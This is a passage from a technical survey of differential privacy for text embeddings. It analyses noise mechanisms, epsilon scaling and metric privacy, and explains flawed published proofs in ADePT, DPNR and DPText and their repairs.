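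The relaxed definition doesn't by itself make the noise small. For embeddings of length 1, the guarantee at epsilon 10 implies plain LDP at epsilon 20. Achieving that same plain guarantee by adding Laplace noise to each entry separately takes noise with a length of about 109. Noise whose probability density depends only on its length is about 30% shorter, but still far longer than the embedding.

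### Sampling on the sphere

Normalised embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, and adding noise moves them off it. *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways to produce a noisy vector that is still on the sphere. One adds planar Laplace noise, generalised to many dimensions, and then normalises the result. Normalising is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The other, the Purkayastha mechanism, samples a point on the sphere directly, with density proportional to e^(−ε · θ), where θ is the angle between that point and the true embedding.

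To run the Purkayastha mechanism, the device first draws an angle θ with density proportional to sin^(n−2)(θ) · e^(−εθ). It then picks a random direction perpendicular to the true embedding and rotates the embedding by θ in that direction. The proof again applies the triangle inequality, this time to angles. It also needs the normalising constants to cancel, which they do because the sphere looks the same from every point.

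The sine factor causes the same problem here as the growing surface did before. At epsilon 10 in 768 dimensions, the most likely angle is about 89 degrees, so the output is almost perpendicular to the true embedding, as a random vector would be. In 16 dimensions at the same epsilon, the most likely angle is about 54 degrees, and the output keeps a good part of the original direction.

Du and colleagues therefore shrink the embedding before adding noise. One linear map reduces it from 768 numbers to 16, and another expands the noisy result afterwards. This raised their classifiers' accuracy from near chance to nearly what it was without noise. Their proof doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so epsilon stays at 10. But the guarantee now applies to distances between the reduced embeddings, which may differ from the distances between the originals.

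*STAMP* (Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) applies directional noise to single tokens instead. It uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(κ · cos θ), and proves that this satisfies metric privacy in the straight-line distance with ε = κ. *STAMP* also groups tokens by sensitivity and importance to the task. Names and dates get a small epsilon, while harmless words that the task depends on get up to four times as much. The guarantee covers only pairs of tokens in the same group, so it doesn't hide which positions in a message hold sensitive words.

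### Elliptical noise and SPARSE

The mechanisms of Feyisetan's and Du's groups spread noise evenly over all directions. Elliptical noise puts more of it on some entries of the embedding than on others. It replaces the ordinary length of z with its Mahalanobis norm:

‖z‖_M = √(z₁²/s₁ + z₂²/s₂ + … + zₙ²/sₙ)

Entries with a larger s get more noise. The norm also obeys the triangle inequality, so the same proof works, but the guarantee now uses the Mahalanobis distance.

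*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARSE, a system that uses elliptical noise. The user specifies a concept to hide by listing words, such as names or diseases. SPARSE collects sentences containing those words and makes a copy of each with the words deleted. It then trains a classifier on the embeddings to tell the two versions apart. At the same time, it learns a mask, which gives each entry of the embedding a number between 0 and 1. A penalty pushes this number towards zero for entries the classifier doesn't need. The entries with high mask values reveal the concept, so they get the most noise.

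Tsai and colleagues tested SPARSE against the reconstruction attack of Morris and colleagues. They measured leakage by the attack's accuracy at predicting the sensitive words, and usefulness by the score on STS12, a benchmark that tests whether embeddings of similar sentences are close together.

| Epsilon | Leakage, spherical noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Usefulness, spherical noise | Usefulness, SPARSE |
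|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 47.5% | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| No noise | 60.1% | 60.1% | 74.3 | 74.3 |

SPARSE does better on both measures, but its advantage is modest at epsilon 10 and almost gone at 40. According to the paper's text, the rival methods achieved "only a 22% reduction" in leakage at epsilon 10, but its table shows them reducing leakage *to* 22%. The Purkayastha mechanism scored within half a point of spherical noise throughout, as one would expect, since in high dimensions both produce an output at nearly the same angle from the original.

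The gains were larger for some kinds of information. In clinical notes at epsilon 10, the attack recovered the patient's sex 88% of the time without noise, 43% with spherical noise and 28% with SPARSE. For diseases, the rates were 70%, 23% and 18%. Hiding one word also partly hid related ones. When the target was a weekday, leakage fell by 76% for the target, 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated ones.

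SPARSE's guarantee can be much weaker than that of spherical noise at the same epsilon, according to Tsai and colleagues' own lemma, although they describe the two as comparable. In straight-line distance, epsilon can be larger by a factor of 1/√c, where c is the smallest of the s values. SPARSE keeps these values above zero by adding one millionth to each, so if the mask is zero for some entry, the factor is 1,000. At epsilon 10, the bound for a difference in that entry becomes 10,000 per unit of distance. In a 768-number embedding, the noise on the entry has a standard deviation of about 0.003, less than the 0.01 that Morris and colleagues tried. SPARSE therefore gives strong protection only to the attributes the user listed. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that unlisted attributes may get less protection.

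The usefulness scores are also surprisingly high. If the embeddings had length 1, spherical noise at epsilon 10 would be 77 times as long as the embeddings, and similarity scores would be close to random. But usefulness fell only from 74 to 61, so either the embeddings were much longer than 1 or the noise was much shorter than the formula gives. In both cases, an epsilon of 10 means something different here than it does in Du's experiments on vectors of length 1.

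### Epsilon per unit of distance

Under metric privacy, epsilon is a rate per unit of distance. Andrés and colleagues point out that an epsilon of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. Unlike locations, embeddings have no natural unit of distance. If an encoder's vectors all became twice as long, the same epsilon would give half the protection.

The distance between neighbouring words varies a lot across word embeddings. Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *dX-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, measured the distance from 5,000 random words to their nearest neighbours. It averages about 5.8 in the 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings and about 1.5 in Word2Vec, another public set of the same dimension. At epsilon 10, the effective epsilon between a typical word and its nearest neighbour is therefore about 58 in GloVe and 15 in Word2Vec. In GloVe, the odds between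 those two words could change by a factor of about 10^25, so the formal guarantee is meaningless even for near-synonyms.

Feyisetan and colleagues wrote that epsilon in their method is generally not comparable with the epsilon of standard LDP, and they did not claim guarantees in the traditional sense. To choose epsilon, they ran the mechanism 1,000 times on each word and counted how often the word came back unchanged and how many different words came out. With 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings at epsilon 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs. These counts are useful for describing the mechanism's typical behaviour, but they don't limit what any observer can infer, as a guarantee must.

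*Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who reports a metric epsilon to state the metric and its scale. For word-level methods, *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that a fair comparison also requires the same total epsilon per document.

### Converting to plain LDP

Du and colleagues state that if there is a largest possible distance between two inputs, metric privacy implies plain LDP, with an epsilon equal to the metric epsilon times that distance. For embeddings of length 1, the largest straight-line distance is 2, so a metric epsilon of 10 becomes a plain epsilon of 20. The largest angle is π, or about 3.14, so with angular distance the same metric epsilon becomes a plain epsilon of about 31.4.

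The guarantee for texts that are closer together is stronger. The table gives the epsilon for particular pairs, at a metric epsilon of 10.

| Cosine similarity of the two embeddings | Pair's epsilon, straight-line distance | Pair's epsilon, angular distance | Best possible accuracy when guessing between them (straight-line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 99.8% |
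| 0 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 99.9999% |
| −1 | 20 | 31.4 | 99.9999998% |

Only near-paraphrases get a meaningful guarantee at this setting. Du and colleagues cite a scale on which a plain epsilon below 10 is strong privacy, 10 to 20 is moderate and 20 or more is weak, and use it to choose their metric epsilons. Converted to plain epsilon, their setting of 10 falls in the weak range for both distances.

The converted figures are upper bounds, and in many dimensions the real leakage is much lower. Suppose an observer must choose between two exactly opposite embeddings after spherical noise at a metric epsilon of 10. In 768 dimensions, the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the best possible guess is right only 64% of the time. With a delta of 0.00001, the mechanism satisfies plain LDP at an epsilon of about 3 rather than 20. In 16 dimensions, the best guess is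 right about 99% of the time. Shrinking the embedding leaves the formal guarantee at 20 but removes most of the extra protection from the long noise vector. The same reduction in noise makes the smaller embedding more useful.

### The missing synonyms

The nearest-word mechanism is meant to replace a word with one of similar meaning, but Asghar and colleagues found that it almost never does. Across the whole range of epsilons and several sets of embeddings, it returned either the original word or an unrelated one, and hardly ever one of the original word's 100 nearest neighbours. When they instead added ordinary Laplace noise to a single number, the results were mostly nearby values over a wide range of epsilons, as expected.

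One example uses 100-dimensional GloVe embeddings at epsilon 10. In the original sentence, Maria Gonzalez, a patient at Riverside Clinic, was diagnosed with depression. The output keeps "Maria", "patient", "clinic" and "diagnosed", but replaces "depression" with "Evanston", a town in Illinois. A few substitutions are plausible, such as "Carvalho" for "Gonzalez", but most are not.

The explanation is geometric. The mechanism returns the original word unless the noise moves the vector more than halfway towards some other word. In the 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, half the distance to the nearest neighbour averages 2.9. At epsilon 10 the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the noisy vector is closer to the original word than to its nearest neighbour about 95% of the time. The nearest neighbour has a much smaller advantage over the remaining words. The noisy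 vector is closer to it than to the second-nearest only if the noise in the direction from the first to the second is less than about 0.28, which happens about 56% of the time. It is closer to the nearest neighbour than to the 101st only about 72% of the time. Any noise large enough to replace the original word therefore gives hundreds of thousands of others a reasonable chance of being returned.

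Asghar and colleagues compare this to applying the mechanism to the US state where a person lives. If the noise moves a resident of Hawaii a moderate distance, they land in the Pacific, and the nearest state is still Hawaii. The same noise moves a resident of Kansas into a neighbouring state. Researchers already knew that isolated points get less protection. The new finding is that in a typical embedding space nearly every word is as isolated as Hawaii. (Despite the paper's title, adding dimensions makes this only slightly worse, since the noise in any one direction grows almost as fast as the gaps between words.)

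Asghar's counts are compatible with an earlier table of outputs from Feyisetan and colleagues, though the two appear to conflict. At one setting in the table, "encryption" became "decryption" or "encrypted", and "hockey" became "nhl". But the table lists only a few outputs per setting and doesn't give their frequencies.

Asghar and colleagues propose a fix that adds a random step after the program finds the nearest word. The program ranks that word's neighbours and outputs the one at rank i with probability proportional to e^(−c · ε · i), where the word itself has rank 0 and c is a constant. With c = 0.04 and epsilon 15, it keeps the word about 45% of the time and otherwise usually moves a few ranks away. The extra step is post-processing, so the guarantee stays the same. In their tests, the original word, close neighbours and distant words then appeared in more balanced proportions. However,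 someone has to find a suitable c by trial for each vocabulary, and the extra step can't correct the result when the noise has already led to an unrelated word.

Other designs change how the mechanism picks a word. *TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and colleagues, 2023) gives every word a score that falls with its distance from the original, adds random noise to the scores instead of the embedding, and outputs the word with the highest noisy score. This adapts to how crowded the region around a word is, and the paper's sentiment classifiers were more accurate with it than with the nearest-word mechanism at the same epsilon. Asghar and colleagues expect the synonym problem to persist in TEM and in elliptical noise, since both still rely on distances. They tested neither, but they did find that a similar method, which samples words directly by distance, also almost never chose close neighbours.

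The finding doesn't apply to Du's method or SPARSE, which release the noisy vector itself and never convert it back into a word.

### Whether protecting nearby meanings is enough

Supporters of metric privacy argue that many tasks need the general meaning of a text but not its exact words. For Tian and colleagues, an observer should find it harder to tell "doctor" from "physician" than "doctor" from "banana". A server that can't tell "doctor" from "banana" can't do anything useful with the message. Feyisetan and colleagues worried that a person's choice of words can identify them like a fingerprint. If the choice between "physician" and "doc" gives someone away, hiding that choice is the right goal.

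The guarantee also limits what a well-informed observer can learn. Andrés and colleagues proved that if an observer has already narrowed the input down to a small region, the output can improve their knowledge within that region only by a factor that depends on the region's size, whatever else they know. So an employer who already knows that an anonymous comment complains about a manager would learn little about how it was phrased, provided that epsilon is small enough for the distances between the possible phrasings.

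The main objection to metric privacy is that people often want to hide the topic of a message. Someone who writes to a helpline about an abortion may not care whether an observer can tell which of two phrasings they used, but they do care whether the observer can tell their message from one about a lost parcel, and metric privacy protects that distinction least. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) makes the related criticism that noise on individual words may fail to hide higher-level concepts, and notes that text altered this way has also proved vulnerable to attacks that identify its author.

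Approximate information can become exact when the observer knows something else. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, an attacker knows that a person is at an airport but not which one. Any useful location query reveals the city, and if the city has only one airport, the attacker then knows where the person is. Similarly, if a manager knows that one employee is on sick leave for a mental illness, a message vaguely about psychiatric medication may identify its author.

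Embedding distance is also a poor measure of harm. Encoders learn it from how people use words, so phrases that occur in similar contexts tend to be close together even when they mean opposite things. "The test was positive" and "the test was negative" are probably near neighbours. Metric privacy would hide the difference between them fairly well, but would do much less to hide that there was a test. A person might want to keep the result, the test or both private, but the encoder's geometry determines which gets more protection.

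Metric privacy suits cases where the topic is already known or harmless and the wording is sensitive. It is a bad fit for medical, legal or political messages whose subject is the sensitive part. In those cases the relevant number is the plain epsilon after conversion, which is 20 or more for the settings researchers typically use.

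## Published proofs that failed when rechecked

In 2021 and 2022, researchers rechecked three published methods for text (ADePT, DPNR and DPText) and found that none provided its stated epsilon. All three were meant to add Laplace noise to a vector that a neural network computes from the text. ADePT and DPNR scaled the noise to a sensitivity that was too small, and DPText drew its noise from the wrong distribution.

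### ADePT and the wrong norm

*ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021), from Amazon's Alexa group, rewrites whole sentences. An encoder turns the sentence into a vector, the program clips the vector to L2 length C and adds noise, and a decoder writes a new sentence from the result. The new sentences can then be used to train an intent classifier, a model that identifies what a request is for, such as booking a flight or playing a song.

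Laplace noise has to be scaled to the L1 sensitivity. Krishna and colleagues took this to be 2C, reasoning that two points in a sphere of radius C are at most 2C apart. That bound holds for straight-line distance, but the L1 distance can be larger.

Habernal showed this with vectors of two numbers, (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3). Each has an L2 length of 0.94C, so clipping doesn't change them. They differ by 4C/3 in each number, which makes the L1 distance 8C/3. ADePT's noise has scale 2C/ε, so the ratio between the two densities can reach

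e^((8C/3) / (2C/ε)) = e^(4ε/3)

The guarantee allows only e^ε, so the theorem is false.

For vectors of n numbers, the true sensitivity is 2C√n, as in the earlier worked example, so the true epsilon is √n times the stated one. The published formula is right only when n is 1. Krishna and colleagues didn't report n, but Habernal considered typical encoders, which produce vectors of 32 to 1,024 numbers, and for these the true epsilon is about 6 to 32 times the stated one.

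ADePT's trained model and clipping length were not available, so Habernal simulated an encoder to estimate how many pairs of texts the error affects. The simulation drew 10,000 random vectors in two ways: with entries spread evenly between −C and C, and with entries from a bell curve concentrated near zero. It then clipped the vectors and counted the pairs more than 2C apart in L1 distance. With 32 entries per vector, almost every pair exceeded that distance.

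Real sentence vectors tend to point in similar directions, so they are closer together than random vectors, but this probably isn't enough to fix the method. By this report's estimate, two random 32-dimensional vectors of length C are typically about 6.4C apart in L1 distance. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would still be about 2.9C apart, and the distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

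Readers of the original paper had little chance of noticing the problem from its results, because Krishna and colleagues plotted accuracy against the variance of the noise (0.25 to 1 for ADePT) and never against epsilon. If C is 1 and the vector has 1,024 numbers, Laplace noise with a variance of 1 has an epsilon of 2.8 by the published formula and about 91 by the correct one.

ADePT also has a version with Gaussian noise, which performed best in the paper's experiments. Habernal's counterexample doesn't apply to it, because the L2 sensitivity really is 2C. But for that version Krishna and colleagues used the classical proof, which holds only for epsilon below 1.

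### DPNR and the missing dimension

*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) presented DPNR, which sends a noisy BERT representation to a server for classification. The user's device rescales each vector so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every entry. Lyu and colleagues set the sensitivity to 1, reasoning that no entry can change by more than 1.

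But the L1 sensitivity is the sum of the changes over all entries. Maheshwari and colleagues gave the vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) as a counterexample. Both are possible after rescaling, and they differ by 1 in every entry, so their L1 distance equals the number of entries. BERT-base embeddings have 768 entries, so a stated epsilon of 0.05 is actually 38.4. They also found the same error in a later method by Plant, Gkatzia and Giuffrida. Both flawed methods followed a 2015 method by Shokri and Shmatikov, which did scale the noise to the number of values sent.

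DPNR's stated unit of protection is a single word, so its neighbouring texts differ by one word. This doesn't repair the proof, because changing one word can change every entry of a BERT representation, and the proof doesn't bound the size of those changes.

The mistake also undoes a further privacy gain that Lyu and colleagues proposed. They showed that deleting a random share μ of the words lowers epsilon to

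ln((1 − μ) · e^ε + μ)

If the device deletes half the words, an epsilon of 1 falls to 0.62. But a stated epsilon of 1 is really 768, and by the same formula, deleting half the words reduces that only to 767.3.

Lyu and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers predicted the sentiment of Trustpilot reviews (TP-US) and the topics of news articles (AG) and blog posts (BLOG).

| Stated epsilon | Corrected epsilon | TP-US | AG | BLOG |
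|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 85.53% | 78.75% | 97.07% |
| 5 | 3,840 | 85.87% | 79.59% | 96.66% |
| 1 | 768 | 85.36% | 79.36% | 96.39% |
| 0.5 | 384 | 85.52% | 79.71% | 96.84% |
| 0.1 | 76.8 | 85.52% | 80.78% | 96.39% |
| 0.05 | 38.4 | 85.65% | 80.87% | 96.69% |
| Always choosing the most common label | – | 79.40% | 57.79% | 34.16% |

Accuracy hardly changes when the noise increases a hundredfold. Lyu and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that BERT resists noise because it was trained on corrupted text and rescales values internally. They planned to study this further.

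Lyu and colleagues also trained attack models to predict private facts from the noisy vectors. On the blog posts, these models predicted the author's age group and gender with an average accuracy of 66% without noise and 50% at a stated epsilon of 0.05. Always choosing the most common answer would score 53%. On the reviews, accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, again slightly below the score for the most common answer. On the news articles, the attack model detected one frequently named person in 82% of the articles that mentioned them before noise was added, and in 8% afterward. The noise thus appeared to remove the private facts while preserving the topic. This may be partly because they trained the encoder with the noise in place, so it could learn to strengthen the features the topic classifier used.

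### Checking DPNR's accuracy against its noise

The published accuracy can be compared with two ceilings. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own.

The stated epsilon limits how accurate a classifier can be. A classifier that ignores the noisy vector does best by always choosing the most common label. By the definition of pure LDP, using the vector can multiply that success rate by at most e^ε. At epsilon 0.05 the factor is 1.05, which caps accuracy at 83.5% for TP-US, 60.8% for AG and 35.9% for BLOG. All three published figures are above these caps. The caps assume that epsilon covers whole texts. DPNR claimed privacy only for single words, but its argument never used that restriction, so it would have covered whole texts if it had been correct. The sensitivity error is enough to explain the excess accuracy, since the true epsilon was not 0.05.

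The other ceiling comes from the noise itself, whatever epsilon one assigns to it. At a stated epsilon of 0.05, the noise on each entry has scale 20, while the entry itself lies between 0 and 1. Compare the output for any true value with the output for a value of 0.5. The two distributions are shifted by at most 0.5, and with Laplace noise that limits the information an entry can carry to

t + e^(−t) − 1, where t = 0.5/20 = 0.025

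This is about 0.00031 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The noise on each entry is independent, so the limits add up to a channel capacity of at most about 0.24 nats for all 768 entries. No encoder or classifier can exceed this, however robust it is to noise. For comparison, a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question takes 0.69 nats.

If the most common label has share p, reaching accuracy a requires at least

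a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

nats. For the blog posts, p is 0.3416 and a is 0.9669, which gives about 0.91 nats, almost four times the capacity. With only 0.24 nats, accuracy could not exceed about 68%.

The other results in the table don't conflict with the stated noise. The reported accuracy requires about 0.01 nats for the reviews, because always choosing the most common label already scores 79%, and 0.12 for the news articles. For the blog posts at a stated epsilon of 0.1, it requires 0.89 nats, below the capacity of 0.94. The conflict in the one remaining cell depends on the assumption that the experiment used 768 numbers and independent noise of the stated scale. Its cause is unknown, but Lyu and colleagues released their code, so running it might settle the question.

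### DPText and the noise that was never negative

DPText, described by Beigi, Alnasser and co-workers in several papers from 2019 onwards and in a patent application, lets the neural network learn epsilon during training. It uses the reparametrisation trick, which draws a random number from a simple distribution and converts it with a formula into a draw from the desired distribution. Training can then adjust the formula's settings, which is difficult when the number is drawn directly from the desired distribution.

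Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, found that DPText combined parts of two correct recipes for Laplace noise. Its formula was

noise = −b · sgn(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|)

where sgn(v) is 1 for a positive v and −1 for a negative one. This gives Laplace noise of scale b if v is drawn evenly from between −0.5 and 0.5. DPText drew v from between 0 and 1.

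When v is below 0.5, the result is positive. For example, v = 0.25 gives 0.69b. When v is above 0.5, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value, so standard numerical software returns "not a number". The code isn't public, so Habernal assumed that the program either replaces these failures with zero or draws again. In both cases the noise is never negative.

Noise that can only raise a value breaks the privacy guarantee. Suppose the true value is either 0 or 1, and the output is 0.1. An observer then knows that the true value is 0, so the privacy loss is infinite.

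Such outputs are common. If b is 1 and the program draws again after a failure, a true value of 0 produces an output below 1 about 63% of the time. If the program replaces failures with zero, half of the entries leave the device without noise.

Habernal also wrote a test that can catch such errors. It runs a mechanism 10 million times on a vector of zeros and 10 million times on a vector of ones. A simple attacker rounds each noisy entry to 0 or 1 and takes a majority vote to guess which vector went in. If the attacker's success implies a privacy loss above epsilon, the mechanism almost certainly breaks its guarantee. A correct Laplace mechanism stayed within its limit for vectors of up to 128 numbers. DPText's loss was infinite at every size, and the loss of a reimplemented ADePT grew with vector size.

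Habernal tested ADePT on vectors of two numbers with a stated epsilon of 0.1 and measured a privacy loss of about 0.195. ADePT's published noise scale limits the loss in this case to 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, so the reimplementation apparently added less noise than the paper prescribes. The two-dimensional counterexample doesn't depend on this test.

### Accuracy that does not fall

More noise should eventually make a classifier less accurate. Habernal investigated DPText because its results looked too good for such low epsilons. DPNR's accuracy stayed flat as noise increased, and Krishna and colleagues noted that ADePT's trade-off between privacy and accuracy could be "non-monotonic", meaning that more noise didn't always reduce accuracy.

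Flat accuracy is a reason to check a method, but it doesn't prove an error. Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal (2022), in *DP-Rewrite*, found the results of another system, DP-VAE, surprisingly good too. Its code was not public, so they could not confirm or refute their suspicion.

*DP-Rewrite* also contains a harmless example of scores that stay flat as epsilon changes. A corrected ADePT, trained on Snips (voice-assistant requests), rewrote the sentences of ATIS (airline enquiries). A classifier trained on the output had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms) between 0.50 and 0.52 at every epsilon from 1 to infinity, probably because the model mostly reproduced sentences it had memorised from Snips, whatever its input. Flat accuracy is more suspicious when it is also close to the result without noise. A better test is to compare accuracy with its ceiling,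 e^ε times the share of the most common label.

### Repairs

Habernal suggested two repairs for ADePT, which were to clip the vector by its L1 length or to keep L2 clipping and scale the noise to 2C√n. Maheshwari and colleagues repaired DPNR with the L1 normalisation described earlier. If DPNR kept rescaling each entry to between 0 and 1, an epsilon of 0.05 would need noise of scale 15,360 on each entry instead of 20. The only repair DPText needs is the correct range for v.

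Igamberdiev and colleagues rebuilt ADePT with L1 clipping and measured how well a classifier trained on rewritten Snips sentences performed.

| Epsilon | F1 score, ADePT trained on Snips | F1 score, ADePT trained on ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Random guessing scores 0.14. With correctly scaled noise, accuracy does collapse, somewhere between epsilon 100 and epsilon 10.

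The difference between the two columns revealed another leak. Following the original paper, the first version of the model trained its decoder without noise on the same private texts that it later rewrote. The decoder can then reproduce private sentences from memory, and noise on the vector gives no protection against this. Such a decoder must be trained on public text or with differential privacy as well.

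In *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023) therefore trained ADePT on public web text and used Gaussian noise with Balle and Wang's exact calibration. The F1 score on Snips was then below 0.15 even at epsilon 500. Training on private text probably accounted for much of the earlier F1 of 0.91 at epsilon 100, although the two experiments also differ in clipping and noise.

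DP-BART limits each entry of its encoder output to between −C and C. For n entries, this gives an L1 sensitivity of 2Cn and an L2 sensitivity of 2C√n. The full output for 20 tokens has 15,360 entries, so a pruned version removes about three quarters of them and is retrained to compensate. Pruning lowered the L2 sensitivity from 24.8 to 12.1, and after further training with noise, the F1 score on Snips reached 0.65 at epsilon 500. The DP-BART paper nevertheless considers even its lowest epsilons too high for real use.

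### What a failed proof says about leakage

A counterexample proves that a privacy guarantee is false, but it doesn't measure how much text leaked. The corrected epsilon can greatly overstate the leak, and this report's calculations for the two sensitivity errors show how large the overstatement can be.

For ADePT with vectors of 1,024 numbers and a stated epsilon of 1, the corrected epsilon is 32, which in principle lets an observer tell two inputs apart with near-certainty. But when the observer must choose between the two vectors furthest apart in L1 distance, the best possible guess is right about 69% of the time, less than the 73% that a true epsilon of 1 permits. Some rare outputs would change the odds far more than e^1 allows. With a delta of 0.00001, the epsilon for this pair is about 4.4.

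For DPNR at a stated epsilon of 0.05, the best guess about which of the two vectors in Maheshwari's counterexample was the input is right about 75% of the time. The maximum would be 51% if epsilon were truly 0.05, and almost 100% at the corrected value of 38.4. The error therefore substantially weakened the guarantee, but the noise still hid a good deal of information about the input.

DPText is different because its flaw often gives observers certainty. Attacks are needed to measure how much text observers could reconstruct from any of these systems. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) attacked six text rewriters, including ADePT, and found that measured leakage can differ greatly between rewriters with similar stated epsilons.

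### Tools for catching such errors

Sensitivity errors also occur in software that specialists maintain. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called Re:cord-play. It runs a program on one dataset and records every call to a function that adds noise, along with the noisy output. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and returns the recorded outputs instead of drawing new noise. The two runs should differ only in the values about to receive noise. The test compares the distance between those values with the program's declared sensitivity.

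Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. In Diffprivlib, a linear regression function computed its sensitivity from only the lower limit of each variable's range. SmartNoise removed extreme values from its data but then computed a result from the original copy. In Synthcity, the formula for the noise scale could give zero, in which case no noise was added. Cebere and colleagues also tested the libraries with infinite and "not a number" values, which clipping often fails to remove because a comparison with "not a number" is always false. Of the libraries they tried, only Google's handled such values consistently.

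These libraries analyse tables or train models, but the same test would apply to embeddings. DPNR declared a sensitivity of 1, so any two sentences whose 768 entries differed by more than 1 in total would have exposed the error, and most pairs of ordinary sentences probably do. Any violation the test finds is a real bug, but a clean result covers only the inputs and program paths that someone tried.

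Language models can check the written proof instead of the code. *DPrivBench* (2026) tests whether they can tell if an algorithm meets its stated guarantee. Strong models did reasonably well on textbook cases based on sensitivity, but none, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was consistently strong on advanced algorithms. Developers have released stronger models since those tests in April 2026. ADePT and DPNR contain textbook errors, so a model could probably have caught them before publication.

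## Learning experiments: training models on noised embeddings

At epsilon 1, correctly scaled Gaussian noise is about 200 times as long as the embedding it hides. Researchers have still trained accurate models on noisy embeddings by collecting vectors from many people, shrinking the embedding, choosing a large epsilon, or protecting only a small unit such as a word. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and use BERT or older word vectors, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but the calculations relating noise to accuracy still apply to newer encoders.

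### The noise-then-train pipeline

Suppose a company wants software that recognises complaints, without collecting its customers' messages. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Each user's device computes an embedding of the message with a public encoder.
2. The device clips or normalises the embedding, which bounds the sensitivity.
3. The device adds noise once and stores the result.
4. The device sends the noisy vector to the server with a label, such as "complaint".
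5. The server trains a classifier on the vectors by gradient descent. It measures the classifier's error on a small batch of vectors, shifts the classifier's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times.

Step 5 is post-processing, so it adds nothing to epsilon, however many times the server passes over the data.

### Noise at every step: DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds noise during training instead. At each step, the server computes a gradient for each example in the batch. A gradient is the list of changes to the model's weights that would reduce the error on that example. The server clips each gradient to a maximum length, adds them up, adds Gaussian noise to the total and updates the model. Every step uses the private texts again, so the privacy loss grows with the number of steps, and the training software has to track the total loss.

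DP-SGD adds one draw of noise per batch, whereas the local pipeline adds separate noise to every vector. DP-SGD can therefore reach a small epsilon with much less damage, but only if the server may see the raw texts. It also needs a lot of computation. Du and colleagues, in their work on sentence embeddings, note that BERT-base has more than 110 million weights, so each gradient has that many numbers, compared with 768 for an embedding. They put the slowdown from DP-SGD at 10 to 100 times, while their own training on noisy embeddings took about as long as ordinary training.

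### Three gaps in the guarantee

The training in step 5 causes no further privacy loss because the device adds noise only once. In the protocol of Du and colleagues, the server keeps updating the encoder, so each user embeds the same sentence again in every epoch (a full pass over the data) and adds fresh noise. By composition, their metric epsilon of 10 becomes 30 after three epochs, which converts to a plain LDP epsilon of 60 for straight-line distance and about 94 for angular distance. Their paper states the composition rule, but its headline epsilon of 10 covers only one epoch.

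A label such as "complaint" reveals something about the message however noisy the vector is, so it needs its own privacy budget. Du and colleagues apply Warner's randomised response to the label, and its epsilon adds to that of the vector. With a metric epsilon of 8 for the vector and up to 3 for the label, accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.19. But randomising the label doesn't hide it if it can be inferred from the vector. At a metric epsilon of 10, their classifier correctly predicts a review's sentiment from the noisy vector 92% of the time. An observer who saw only a label randomised at epsilon 1 would be right 73% of the time.

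The third gap is that the guarantee covers the noisy vector, but not a server that tunes the encoder on raw private text. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) raises this objection to DPNR, which requires the service provider to train the user-side encoder on users' raw data. When the encoder was frozen to comply with local privacy, noisy sentence vectors gave poor accuracy in pilot tests, so the paper adds noise to individual tokens instead and pretrains BERT on public text with the same kind of noise. This pretraining made the model considerably better at handling noisy input, and it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses no private data.

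Du and colleagues write that their server can update the entire model without the raw sentences, though it could also leave the encoder frozen. But the gradient for any layer before the noise depends on the raw text. For the linear map that shrinks the embedding, the gradient is an error signal multiplied by the raw embedding. A simulation on one cluster can compute this because it has all the texts. In a real deployment, users would have to compute these gradients and send them to the server, and the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover them.

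### Noise as a penalty on large weights

A linear model shows exactly how noisy inputs affect training. It predicts a number y from an embedding x as w · x, which multiplies each entry of x by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the device sends x + z, where the noise z is independent of x and y and each of its entries is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error on one record is

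E[(w·(x + z) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y) · E[w·z] + E[(w·z)²]

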